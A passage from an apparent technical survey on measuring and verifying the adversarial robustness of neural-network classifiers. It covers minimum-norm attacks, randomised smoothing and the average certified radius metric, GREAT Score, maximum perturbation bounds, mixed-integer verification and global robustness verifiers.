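Dividing the capped mean by ε gives the probability that a random input withstands an attacker whose limit is drawn uniformly from 0 to ε. At ε = 20, B's capped mean is 18.5, so its probability is 92.5%, compared with 82.5% for A. B scores higher even though it has more failures at 20, because all its inputs withstand attackers with limits below 15.

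Bastani and colleagues' results include a real case of falling severity. In the table below, the last column is calculated from the other two with the formula above. The fine-tuned networks were trained on examples from the linear program, for two rounds (LeNet) or one (Network-in-Network).

| Network | Attack used to measure | Frequency at 20 | Severity at 20 | Mean of min(ρ, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
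| LeNet, original | L-BFGS | 1.32% | 11.9 | 19.89 |
| LeNet, original | linear program | 7.15% | 12.4 | 19.46 |
| LeNet, fine-tuned | linear program | 5.03% | 11.7 | 19.58 |
| Network-in-Network, original | linear program | 61.5% | 2.82 | 9.43 |
| Network-in-Network, fine-tuned | linear program | 59.6% | 3.88 | 10.39 |

Fine-tuning LeNet lowered the adversarial frequency as measured with the linear program, but severity apparently worsened, falling from 12.4 to 11.7, while the capped mean rose. On Network-in-Network, all three measures improved. The images that failed there did so after an average change of only about 3 brightness steps, which severity measures and frequency does not.

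The two rows for the original LeNet show another problem with severity. The linear program found more than five times as many adversarial examples as L-BFGS but gave a higher severity (12.4 against 11.9). A stronger attack lowers severity by finding nearer examples for some inputs, but raises it by finding the first examples for other inputs, often at distances not far below ε. An attack's severity figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true one. The capped mean from an attack is always an upper bound on the true capped mean, since the attack can only overestimate each distance. Estimating severity also requires an attack that searches for small changes. The fast gradient sign method found few examples, all at distance ε, so they gave no information about severity.

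### How minimum-norm attacks search for ρ

Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that succeeds. One example shows how three of them work. An attacker can darken a single pixel of a picture in steps. The top label starts with a lead of 30 over its only rival, and the lead shrinks by 5 per step for the first four steps and by 2 per step after that. The lead is 10 after four steps and zero after nine, so ρ = 9.

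**DeepFool** treats the network as linear, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats:

1. At the current point, compute the lead g of the original label over each rival and the gradient w of that lead.
2. If the network were linear, the ℓ2 distance to each rival's boundary would be g/‖w‖₂. Choose the rival with the smallest distance.
3. Move the input by −(g/‖w‖₂²) · w, which would bring this lead to zero in a linear network.
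4. If the label has not changed, return to step 1 from the new point. At the end, move slightly further so that the input crosses the boundary.

In the example, the first pass starts with a lead of 30 and a slope of 5, so it moves 6 steps. The true lead there is still 6 and the slope is now 2, so the second pass moves another 3 steps and reaches 9.

DeepFool is fast because it needs only a few passes, but at each step it moves toward the boundary that is nearest according to a linear approximation of the network at the current point. On the earlier one-pixel network with a ReLU unit, it would make the same mistake as the linear program and return a distance of 24 instead of 12.

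**Carlini and Wagner's attack** (2017) turns the search into one minimisation with a penalty. In the form that Li and colleagues give, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + λ · max( f_y(x + δ) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ), 0 ),

where f_y is the network's output for the original label and f_k its output for a rival. The first term keeps the change small. The second is the remaining lead, and it vanishes once a rival has caught up. The L-BFGS attack has a similar structure, but its second term is the network's loss, which does not stop at zero when the label changes.

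The weight λ sets how much the lead term counts relative to the size of the change. In the example, with λ = 6, the minimum lies at 6 steps, where the original label still leads by 6, so the attack fails. From λ = 9 upwards, the minimum lies at the boundary, 9 steps away. If λ is far too large, the gradient comes almost entirely from the lead term, and in a real network the optimiser tends to settle on a larger change than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search over λ, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the smallest successful change. According to Li and colleagues, the usual setting is 1,000 optimisation steps for each of 9 values of λ, or 9,000 gradient computations per image.

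**The fast minimum-norm attack**, which Pintor, Roli, Brendel and Biggio published in 2021, avoids these repeated runs by adjusting a radius during a single search. Each iteration takes one gradient step that reduces the lead, then moves the input back within the current radius of the original. The attack shrinks the radius by a small percentage if the result is adversarial and enlarges it otherwise. The percentage decreases over time, so the radius moves back and forth around the boundary in smaller and smaller steps.

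Suppose the attack in the example has succeeded at radius 12 and changes the radius by 10% at a time. It succeeds again at 10.8 and 9.7, then fails at 8.7. It then reduces the step to 5%, increases the radius to 9.2 and succeeds. This radius is within about 2% of ρ. The same procedure works for other norms, since only the rule for pulling the input back changes.

The average distance found by any attack is an upper bound on the mean minimum distance. How tight the bound is depends on how accurately the attack finds the nearest adversarial examples.

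### Randomised smoothing

The average of certified radii is a lower bound on the mean distance. A verifier can compute these radii for small networks. For larger ones, they most commonly come from *randomised smoothing*, which replaces the network with a new classifier whose robustness is easier to prove.

Take a base network f and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an input x. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often to such noisy copies. Let p_A be the probability of that label, and let q(p) be the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so that q(0.5) = 0 and q(0.9) = 1.28. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if p_A is at least 0.5, no change with an ℓ2 length below

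R = σ · q(p_A)

alters the smoothed classifier's label. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The proof works because moving x by a distance d only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and two clouds whose centres are close overlap heavily. The label's probability drops fastest if the base network separates it from the other labels by a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, q of the probability falls from q(p_A) by only d/σ. It reaches q(0.5) = 0 when d = σ · q(p_A), so the label keeps its majority up to that distance.

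This formula assumes the worst case, in which a single other label has all of the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues also give a sharper version, (σ/2) · (q(p_A) − q(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the second most likely label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the sharper version can certify an input even when p_A is below one half. For p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, it certifies a radius of 0.36σ, while the simpler formula certifies none.

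In practice nobody knows p_A exactly, so the certifier runs the base network on N noisy copies of the input, counts the labels and computes a lower limit for p_A that is wrong with probability at most α. With the usual settings of N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, because even if all the copies receive the same label, the lower limit is α^(1/N), slightly below 1. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier and gives no bound on the base network's own ρ. Each prediction by the smoothed classifier also requires running the base network many times.

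### Average certified radius

The *average certified radius* (ACR) is the mean of R over a test set, counting R as zero for every input that the smoothed classifier mislabels. Researchers have used it since 2020 to compare methods of training the base network. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences. Ten of them customised the network and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR alone and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

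Sun and colleagues argue that the field should abandon ACR. They begin with a classifier that always returns the same label. All noisy copies of an input agree, so its radius is limited only by N. The classifier is correct only on inputs of one class, and the rest count as zero, but the radii on that class grow with N and raise the average without limit. A large enough N therefore gives this useless classifier an ACR above any target.

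They then compare it with a better classifier, which labels every input correctly and has p_A = 0.9 everywhere. The data set has two equally common classes, and σ = 1.

| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant label | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers by radius changes twice as the number of copies grows, although neither classifier changes. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the larger radius, because the other one's radius cannot exceed q(0.9) = 1.28.

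The first part of this argument also applies to the mean minimum distance. A constant classifier has no adversarial examples in the label-change sense, so ρ is infinite wherever it is right, and so is the mean. Capping the distances fixes this. If every radius above 1 counts as 1, the constant classifier scores 0.5 for all three numbers of copies, and the better classifier scores higher each time. But the cap is a threshold, which averaging distances was meant to avoid.

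The second part of the argument is specific to smoothing. The function q rises very steeply near 1, so easy inputs, on which the base network is almost always right under noise, dominate the average. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, as large a gain as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on a hard input. Improvements below p_A = 0.5 add nothing to ACR. Above that threshold, an improvement on an easy input can add more than 1,000 times as much as an equal improvement on a hard one.

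To find out whether this had influenced research, Sun and colleagues compared published training methods with *Gaussian training*, which only adds noise to the training images. For the Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5, the average gradient from easy inputs was 0.45 times as large as the average from hard inputs. For CAT-RS, the published method with the highest ACR, the ratio was 4.28, so easy inputs influenced the network much more than hard ones did.

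They also tried to raise ACR on purpose by neglecting hard inputs. Starting from Gaussian training, they made three changes. After a warm-up period they discarded the training images with low p_A. They showed the network the remaining images more often the larger their certified radius was. And for each random noise vector they searched for a nearby one of the same length that made the base network fail, which pushes p_A closer to 1 on inputs that are already easy. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

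| Training method | ACR | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

Their method had the highest ACR at all three noise levels they tested, though only by 0.002 and 0.003 at the two lower ones. On ImageNet, it recovered between 85% and 97% of the best published method's gain over Gaussian training. The network with the highest ACR in the table also mislabels the most unaltered images.

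The three changes contributed unequally to this loss. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images on its own raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and lowered accuracy at radius 0 only from 81.3% to 81.2%. Searching for harmful noise on its own raised ACR to 0.537 but lowered that accuracy to 76.7%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from pushing easy inputs further rather than from discarding hard ones.

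In the table, both networks with a high ACR certify more images than the Gaussian one from radius 0.5 upwards, so ACR ranks them correctly for someone who needs protection at radius 1.0. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii, but they object that a single average hides the losses at small ones.

When N and α are fixed, they recommend instead reporting certified accuracy at several radii, with the best σ for each. If N and α vary, they recommend publishing the whole distribution of p_A, estimated with a large N. One network is better than another under any settings if, for every p between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its inputs has p_A of at least p. Often neither network meets this condition, and the comparison then depends on which radii matter to the user.

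### GREAT Score

Li and colleagues propose a much cheaper estimate of the mean distance, which needs neither attacks nor a verifier. A generative model, a program that turns random vectors into realistic pictures, produces labelled test images. The classifier's outputs are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each image then receives the score

√(π/2) · max( output for the correct label − highest other output, 0 ),

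and the GREAT Score is the average over all images. An image on which the classifier is certain and correct scores √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, and a mislabelled one scores 0. Since one pass through the classifier is enough, Li and colleagues measured speeds 800 to 2,000 times those of AutoAttack. For one large network, the time per image fell from about 61 seconds to 0.04.

They present each score as a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example, but their proof does not establish this. It uses a theorem, related to the one behind randomised smoothing, that a function averaged over Gaussian noise changes only slowly when its input shifts. Here the noise is the generator's random vector, so the theorem limits the effect of shifting that vector, whereas an attacker changes the pixels of the generated image.

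The claim fails in a simple case. Suppose a network labels an image correctly and the nearest adversarial example is 0.1 away. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves ρ at 0.1 but raises the softmax confidence, which raises the score to almost 1.25. Li and colleagues checked 20 images on one network and found every score below the distance from Carlini and Wagner's attack. But that distance is an upper bound on ρ, so a score below it could still exceed ρ, and the check doesn't confirm a lower bound. They also left out networks with a robust accuracy of zero, where high confidence and tiny distances are most likely to occur together.

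GREAT Score may still be useful for ranking networks that have been trained to be robust. Across 17 such networks for CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with RobustBench's robust accuracy was 0.66 before calibration and 0.90 after. Calibration rescales the outputs so that the ranking agrees as well as possible with the distances from Carlini and Wagner's attack, so the higher correlation depends on running an attack. It also depends on the form of rescaling. Li and colleagues tried four forms, which gave correlations with RobustBench from −0.50 to 0.90, and adopted the best.

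Each score came from 500 generated images. The paper's own bound on the sampling error is too loose to be useful with that many images. It allows an error of about 0.8 at 95% confidence, while the uncalibrated scores of the 17 networks lie between 0.11 and 0.58. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives about 0.08, which is small enough to separate the top of the list from the bottom but not neighbouring entries. The generated images may also be slightly too easy, because every network scored the same or lower on 500 real test images.

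Because the method uses only a classifier's outputs, Li and colleagues could apply it to six commercial and public services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All six scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without them. For one service, DeepFace, they compared the scores with robust accuracy under Square Attack, the gradient-free component of AutoAttack. Faces with glasses had a score of 0.763 and a robust accuracy of 65.8%, against 0.969 and 89.0% for faces without them. Old faces did better than young faces on both measures. The two measures ranked the four groups differently, however, because old faces had the highest score, 0.979, but a lower robust accuracy, 84.4%, than faces without glasses.

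## The largest perturbation that leaves the output unchanged

To show that a safety-critical system works, engineers need a perturbation size below which the network's output is safe on every input it may receive. An average distance doesn't provide this, because it guarantees nothing about a particular input. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) defines such a threshold, the *maximum perturbation bound* Φ, and computes it for several small networks.

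One of the main arguments for Φ is that it can serve as a contract between design teams. If a self-driving car's network tolerates any total sensor error below Φ, the sensor designers only have to keep the error below that limit and don't need to know how the network works. The network's designers can likewise ignore the details of the sensors. An adversarial frequency of 1% or a mean distance of 25 steps cannot serve as a contract, because the sensor designers could not work out from either figure which errors are always acceptable.

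For a single input, the largest harmless perturbation is ρ. The smallest ρ in the test set, 2 steps for A and 15 for B, gives a guarantee for those ten inputs, but an eleventh might fail after one step. Cheng and colleagues object to earlier measures, including those of Bastani and colleagues, because those measures depend on samples or on the distribution of the data. Their own measure, Φ, covers all possible inputs.

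### Confidence and rank

A bound over all inputs still needs exceptions, because no useful classifier is robust everywhere. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that a requirement without exceptions would force the network to give every input the same label. A series of changes, each smaller than ε, can turn any picture into any other, and the label could not change at any step.

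Cheng and colleagues therefore consider only inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. Let p_j(x) be the softmax probability of class j. For a confidence factor α ≥ 1 and a rank k, the bound Φ_m for class m is the largest value with the following property. Take any input x for which

p_m(x) ≥ α · p_j(x) for every other class j,

and any change δ whose ℓ1 norm, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, is below Φ_m. Then fewer than k other classes have a probability at x + δ that equals or exceeds that of class m. The network's bound Φ is the smallest Φ_m over all classes.

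With k = 1, no other class can become as probable as class m, so the label cannot change. Φ is then the smallest ℓ1 distance ρ among all inputs that meet the confidence condition, if a tie counts as a change of label. For any ε below Φ, the adversarial frequency among these inputs is zero, whatever distribution they come from. With k = 2, class m only has to stay among the two most probable classes, so one other class may overtake it.

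The factor α excludes inputs for which the network's top two classes have nearly equal probabilities. If a picture has a probability of 35% for "5" and 34% for "0", the ratio is 1.03, so α = 1.1 excludes it. If α = 1, a picture whose top two classes tie also qualifies. With k = 1, such a picture fails without any perturbation, so Φ is zero. With k = 2, the same happens if three classes tie for the top. Any α above 1 rules out these ties and makes Φ positive, because a perturbation must then close a gap of at least a fixed size between the largest logit and another class's logit before the two can be equal.

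The minimum top-class probability that a given α implies depends on the number of classes. Cheng and colleagues write that α = 25 restricts the analysis to inputs with a probability above 0.95. This is correct for two classes, where the lowest qualifying probability is 25/26, or about 0.96. But with ten classes, each of the other nine can have 1/25 of the top probability, so an input with a top probability of only 25/34, or about 0.74, can qualify.

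### Dependence on the scale of the logits

For a linear network with two classes, Φ has a simple formula. Let the first class lead the second by w·x + b in the logits, and let the inputs take any real values. Since the ratio of two softmax probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits, an input qualifies if this lead is at least ln α. The inputs that fail most easily have a lead of exactly ln α. The cheapest way to remove it under the ℓ1 norm is to change only the input with the largest weight, so for k = 1

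Φ = ln α / (largest |w_i|).

In the two-pixel example from the beginning, the lead shrinks by 3 for each step we darken the first pixel and by 4 for each step we darken the second. For α = 25, ln α is 3.22, so Φ is 3.22/4, or about 0.8 steps. A picture with a lead of 35 has a ρ of 8.75 steps. Φ is smaller because it reflects the least confident pictures that qualify.

Doubling all the logits doesn't change any label or ρ, but it raises the largest weight to 8, so Φ falls to 0.4 steps. The doubled network assigns higher probabilities to its labels for the same pictures, so some pictures closer to the boundary now meet the condition α = 25. In any network, doubling the logits squares the ratio between two probabilities, so the doubled network's Φ at α = 25 equals the original's at α = 5.

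This undermines Cheng and colleagues' proposal to use Φ for comparing networks objectively. In the linear example, a developer could increase Φ tenfold by dividing all logits by ten, without changing any decision. Fewer inputs would then qualify for the guarantee, so a comparison at equal α should at least report what share of realistic inputs each network's bound covers. The contract with the sensor designers remains valid because it concerns one network and states its α.

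### The mixed-integer program

Cheng and colleagues compute Φ_m by searching for the smallest change that breaks the guarantee. Neither the original input x nor the change δ is known in advance, so the search needs two copies of the network, one that processes x and one that processes x + δ. With z_j for the logit of class j, the problem is to minimise |δ₁| + … + |δ_d| under these conditions:

- at x, the logit of class m exceeds every other logit by at least ln α;
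- at x + δ, at least k other logits are equal to or higher than z_m;
- in both copies, every unit's output follows from its inputs.

The condition on the logits replaces the softmax exactly, because both probabilities in p_m ≥ α · p_j have the same denominator. Cancelling it and taking logarithms leaves z_m ≥ z_j + ln α. Each rival class also has a variable that is 1 if its logit has reached that of class m and 0 otherwise, and these variables must add up to at least k.

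The ReLU units need the same kind of variable. For a unit with input u and output v, let b be 0 or 1, and let M be a constant that neither v nor the size of u can exceed. The *big-M* encoding consists of four inequalities:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ u, v ≤ u + (1 − b)M, v ≤ bM.

If b = 1, the second and third inequalities force v = u. If b = 0, the first and last force v = 0. The constraints are linear except that some variables must be whole numbers, which makes this a *mixed-integer program*. This program covers all the ReLU modes, whereas Bastani and colleagues kept only those the network uses at x.

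A solver first lets each b take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program and a lower bound on the minimum. It then fixes one b at 0 and at 1, solves both versions, and keeps splitting the problem this way. It discards a branch if its lower bound is no lower than the best solution's value so far. If the solver stops early, its overall lower bound is still a safe perturbation size.

The choice of M strongly affects the speed. Suppose a unit computes u = 3p − 2q + 1 from two inputs between 0 and 1. When u = 0, the true output is 0, but with M = 10,000 and b = 0.5, the relaxed inequalities allow any output up to 5,000, so the first lower bounds are almost useless. *Interval arithmetic* finds a better M by computing the range of every unit from the ranges of its inputs. Here u lies between −1 and 4, so M = 4 is enough, and the relaxed output in the same case is at most 2. If a unit's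 range is entirely positive or negative, the unit has only one possible mode and needs no yes-or-no variable.

Cheng and colleagues tighten these constants further by solving small integer programs that cover two or more layers at a time. They also make the solver split on units in early layers first, because those units influence all later layers. They then find one sufficiently confident input and compute the smallest harmful change to it, which gives the solver an upper bound on Φ_m and a starting solution.

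### Results for small networks

Cheng and colleagues report Φ_m for two kinds of network. One network has 27 sensor inputs and 15 hidden neurons and controls an agent in a simple game. The others have 70 hidden neurons and make driving decisions in a simulated highway game. Each driving row is for a different network or output class.

| Network | α | Φ_m | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
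| Agent | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Agent | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| Agent | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.1 |
| Driving, 30 inputs | 4.0 | 11.3 | 422 |
| Driving, 30 inputs | 78.0 | 69.9 | 86 |
| Driving, 45 inputs | 13.5 | 7.6 | 124 |
| Driving, 60 inputs | 2.3 | 0.81 | 2,247 |

For the agent, Φ_m rises from 0.15 to 1.27 as α increases, which is more than a factor of eight. In the linear example, Φ_m would be proportional to ln α, which grows by a factor of about 5.6 over the same range. The reported robustness therefore depends heavily on the choice of α.

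The slowest of the four runs had the lowest α and took 37 minutes, although the solver ran 360 parallel processes on the driving networks. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes need a high α to make the problem manageable. A high α leaves fewer inputs to search but more inputs without a guarantee. If α exceeds the highest confidence the network can reach for a class, no input qualifies and the program has no solution.

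All the experiments used k = 2, so the bounds guarantee only that the original class stays among the two most probable. For the 60-input driving network, this holds when the total error across all readings is below 0.81, or about 0.013 per reading if the error is spread evenly. Even within that limit, another action may overtake the original one, so the controller may still change its decision. A bound with k = 1 would rule this out, but it can be no larger than the k = 2 bound.

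For networks that recognise handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues tested single images against a fixed limit instead of computing Φ. On one image and a network with 200 hidden neurons, the solver reached the one-hour time limit both with M = 10,000 and with interval bounds. With the tighter constants and the better order of splitting, it finished in 66 seconds. For two other images on the same network, no version finished within an hour.

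### Exact distances for single inputs

For a single input, x and its label are fixed, so the program needs only one copy of the network. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* describes a program that minimises the distance from x to x′, where every pixel of x′ must have a valid value and the network must mislabel x′. The minimum is ρ, and the distance can be measured in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

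The paper also improves the encoding of ReLU units by using separate limits L and H for the lowest and highest values of u:

v ≤ u − L(1 − b), v ≤ Hb.

For the unit with a range from −1 to 4, the relaxed output at u = 0 is at most 0.8, compared with 2 for M = 4. The program first computes these limits with interval arithmetic, then uses slower linear programs only where they could still help. It stops refining a unit's range once the limits show that the unit cannot switch modes.

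If ε is fixed, x′ must lie in a small ball around x, and the program can also use this to narrow the range of every unit. In a test on an MNIST network at ε = 0.1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), the full method took 3.5 seconds per image. Without this narrowing it took 58 seconds, and with a single M instead of the separate limits it took 4,598 seconds.

These improvements produced the first exact adversarial frequencies for MNIST classifiers. The table shows one architecture with 4,804 ReLU units, trained separately for each ε. Images that the network mislabels without any perturbation count as failures in all the figures.

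| ε | Error on unaltered images | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Best earlier proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

Projected gradient descent underestimated the failure rate by only 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1, but by nearly 10 points at ε = 0.4, where the earlier certificates overestimated it by even more.

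The largest network in the paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier, had 107,496 units, which is large for an exact method. At ε = 8/255, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. However, the network mislabelled 73% of the images even without a perturbation.

The number of units predicted verification time poorly, because only the units that can switch modes within the ball add yes-or-no variables to the search. Two MNIST networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLU units each, but were trained differently. In one, an average of 121 units could switch, and verification took 3.5 seconds. In the other, 546 units could switch, and it took 136 seconds.

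### Binary search with a verifier

A verifier that only answers yes or no for a given ε can also find ρ, to any desired precision. Suppose ρ is 18 steps and an attack has already found an adversarial example at 32. The search then proceeds by halving the interval that must contain ρ:

1. At ε = 16, the verifier proves robustness, so ρ is at least 16.
2. At ε = 24, it finds an adversarial example. If this example lies at a distance of 21, ρ is between 16 and 21.
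3. At ε = 18.5, it finds another, at a distance of 18.2 for instance.
4. At ε = 17.1, it proves robustness, so ρ is between 17.1 and 18.2.

Each run at least halves the interval, so ten runs reduce its width by a factor of more than 1,000. The runs that test values closest to ρ are often the slowest, because the verifier has no easy counterexample to find and little margin for proving robustness. If it runs out of time on one of these runs, the search still yields upper and lower bounds on ρ. The same method would find Φ if the verifier could check all confident inputs at once.

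### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. If an efficient algorithm could do this for every network, efficient algorithms would also exist for thousands of other problems for which none is known, such as finding a round trip through many cities within a given distance limit.

Even approximating the distance is hard for ℓ1 changes, the kind that Cheng and colleagues use, although some NP-complete problems are easier to approximate than to solve exactly. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a quantity that vanishes as n grows. For 100,000 neurons, ln n is about 11.5. The theorem concerns growing n, so this number only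 indicates the scale, but it suggests that an efficient method could not guarantee even a tenth of the true distance on every network of that size.

The proof starts from the *set cover* problem. In a simplified example, a town wants to build as few fire stations as possible so that every district has one nearby. The corresponding network has one input for each possible site, all starting at 0. Its label changes only if every input is 0 or 1 and every district has at least one nearby site with the value 1, which ReLU units can check. Each station adds 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the change, so ρ is the smallest number of stations that serves the whole town. An algorithm that approximated ρ well would also approximate this number well, but earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm can approximate it within a factor of about ln n unless P = NP.

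The paper also shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, even some running times longer than polynomial are too short to achieve this approximation.

Such theorems concern the worst possible network, so a method may still do well on typical ones. The same paper presents two fast methods for computing lower bounds. One, Fast-Lin, replaces each ReLU unit that can switch modes with two parallel lines, one above and one below the unit's true output. For the unit whose input ranges from −1 to 4, the lines are 0.8u and 0.8(u + 1). Combining these lines through all the layers gives explicit limits on the logits without a search. On small networks, the lower bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact distance, and computing them was more than 10,000 times faster than computing the exact distance. The methods also handled networks with over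 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on a single processor core.

### From Φ to a confidence threshold

A bound over all inputs is harder to compute than ρ because the second copy of the network doubles the number of yes-or-no variables, which doubles the exponent in the worst-case running time. Also, x can be any picture and isn't restricted to a small ball, so each unit has a wider range and fewer units have a fixed mode.

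Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, reverse Cheng and colleagues' question by fixing the perturbation and looking for the lowest confidence above which no input fails. They measure confidence as the gap between the two highest logits. In the two-pixel example, changing each pixel by at most one step can close a gap of 3 + 4 = 7, so the threshold is 7. Doubling the logits raises it to 14, so the threshold depends on the scale of the logits, as Φ does.

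Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the most confident input that the perturbation can still push across a boundary. It handles ℓ∞ changes and six others, including shifts, changes of brightness and the blackening of a small square. Three techniques reduce the work:

- The program uses relations between the two copies. If the perturbation blackens a single pixel, every unit in the first layer that doesn't depend on this pixel has the same value in both copies, and one variable can serve for both.
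- An attack looks for confident inputs together with perturbations that fool the network. A normal attack starts from a given picture and changes only the perturbation, but this one adjusts the picture as well.
- The solver maintains an upper and a lower limit on the threshold, so stopping it early still gives a usable interval.

VHAGaR took 72 seconds to find the exact threshold for a blackened patch on a convolutional MNIST network with 540 neurons. This is an easier case than an ℓ∞ ball because the perturbation leaves the attacker no choice. Across networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10, VHAGaR's average gap between the two limits was 1.9 after at most three hours, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, a general-purpose verifier.

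Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tested how much relying on samples misses. VHAGaR found failing inputs whose confidence was on average 9.2 times that of the most confident failures found from a data set, and 25.6 times that of the failures found from random pictures. This supports Cheng and colleagues' objection to sample-based measures. But VHAGaR searches all possible combinations of pixel values, so the worst input may be noise that no camera would record.

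### Verifying pairs of inputs

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) also uses a confidence condition, but to define a yes-or-no question about pairs of inputs. It fixes ε and a confidence level, then checks that no change within ε can turn a confident prediction into a different one. Repeating the check with different values of ε would locate a bound like Φ.

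Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found that networks that seem secure can fail this definition. They propose a *symmetric* version, under which two nearby inputs must have the same label only if the network is confident about both. Suppose the required confidence is 90%, and a small change turns a "5" with 95% confidence into a "3" with 60%. This is a failure under the original definition but not under the symmetric one. In the linear example, the lead must now fall from ln α to −ln α instead of to zero, which doubles the tolerated perturbation.

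This weaker, symmetric guarantee makes sense if a person reviews every low-confidence prediction. If the system instead acts on its top label regardless of confidence, it will also act on low-confidence errors, which the guarantee doesn't rule out.

The tool TwoSafe avoids searching through the ReLU modes. It represents the possible values of a layer with a *zonotope*, which consists of a centre and a set of directions in which the values can move by a limited amount. TwoSafe can compute the effect of a linear layer on a zonotope exactly. For a ReLU unit that can switch modes, it uses a linear approximation and adds a new direction to cover the error. The resulting zonotope includes every value the layer can take, and usually some that it cannot, so a single pass is an incomplete check.

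TwoSafe follows both inputs through the network and tracks a third zonotope for their difference. Take again the unit that computes 3p − 2q + 1, and suppose p and q each differ by at most 0.01 between the two inputs. Using these differences directly, TwoSafe finds that the unit's two values differ by at most 3 · 0.01 + 2 · 0.01 = 0.05. The ranges alone would give a bound of 5, because each value can lie anywhere between −1 and 4.

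General-purpose verifiers can handle such questions too. Boetius and Leue show how to combine two copies of a network with two small auxiliary networks. One generates every pair of inputs within ε of each other, and the other turns the pair of outputs into a number that is negative exactly when they violate the requirement. An existing verifier can then treat the combination as a single network. This works for several definitions of global robustness, including one that replaces the confidence condition with an extra label meaning "not robust here". Under that definition, two nearby inputs must have the same label unless the network gives at least one of them the extra label.

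### Restricting the search to realistic inputs

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) addresses the problem of meaningless inputs by verifying the classifier only on inputs that resemble real data. It uses a *flow model*, an invertible neural network trained to convert random vectors into pictures. By design, the most likely pictures come from vectors close to the origin. Limiting the vector's ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm therefore selects the most likely pictures, for example the top 90%, and a verifier can express this limit as linear constraints. The flow model is piecewise linear, so the verifier can process it together with the classifier.

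No change within ε may then alter the label of any likely picture. This requirement doesn't depend on confidence, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it. But it can hold only if no boundary between labels runs through the set of likely pictures or within ε of it. Abu Zaid and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their experiment by using a flow model of only the digit zero.

The experiment used a two-layer MNIST classifier with 91% accuracy. With ε = 0.001, verifying the whole region at once took 3.7 seconds, about as long as verifying 160 to 170 pictures one by one. The test set contains about 1,000 pictures of each digit, so the joint check could save time. However, the verification tool behaved erratically when it combined several networks, and the region tested was a small box containing less than 1% of the intended pictures. The experiment therefore shows that the method can run, but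 not that it can certify a realistic share of the data.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the flow model. If the model assigns a low likelihood to some kind of real picture, the proof does not cover it. For the digit models, statistical checks suggested that the high-likelihood regions covered the real digits well but probably also included some unrealistic pictures, which makes the requirement stricter than necessary.

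### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

Methods that cover all inputs still work only on much smaller networks than methods for single inputs:

| Source | Inputs covered | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | all confident inputs | 70 hidden neurons |
| *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* | all confident inputs | 15 ReLU units |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | all confident inputs | 540 neurons, with a blackened patch |
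| Athavale and colleagues | all pairs of confident inputs | 500 ReLU units, or six layers of 50 |
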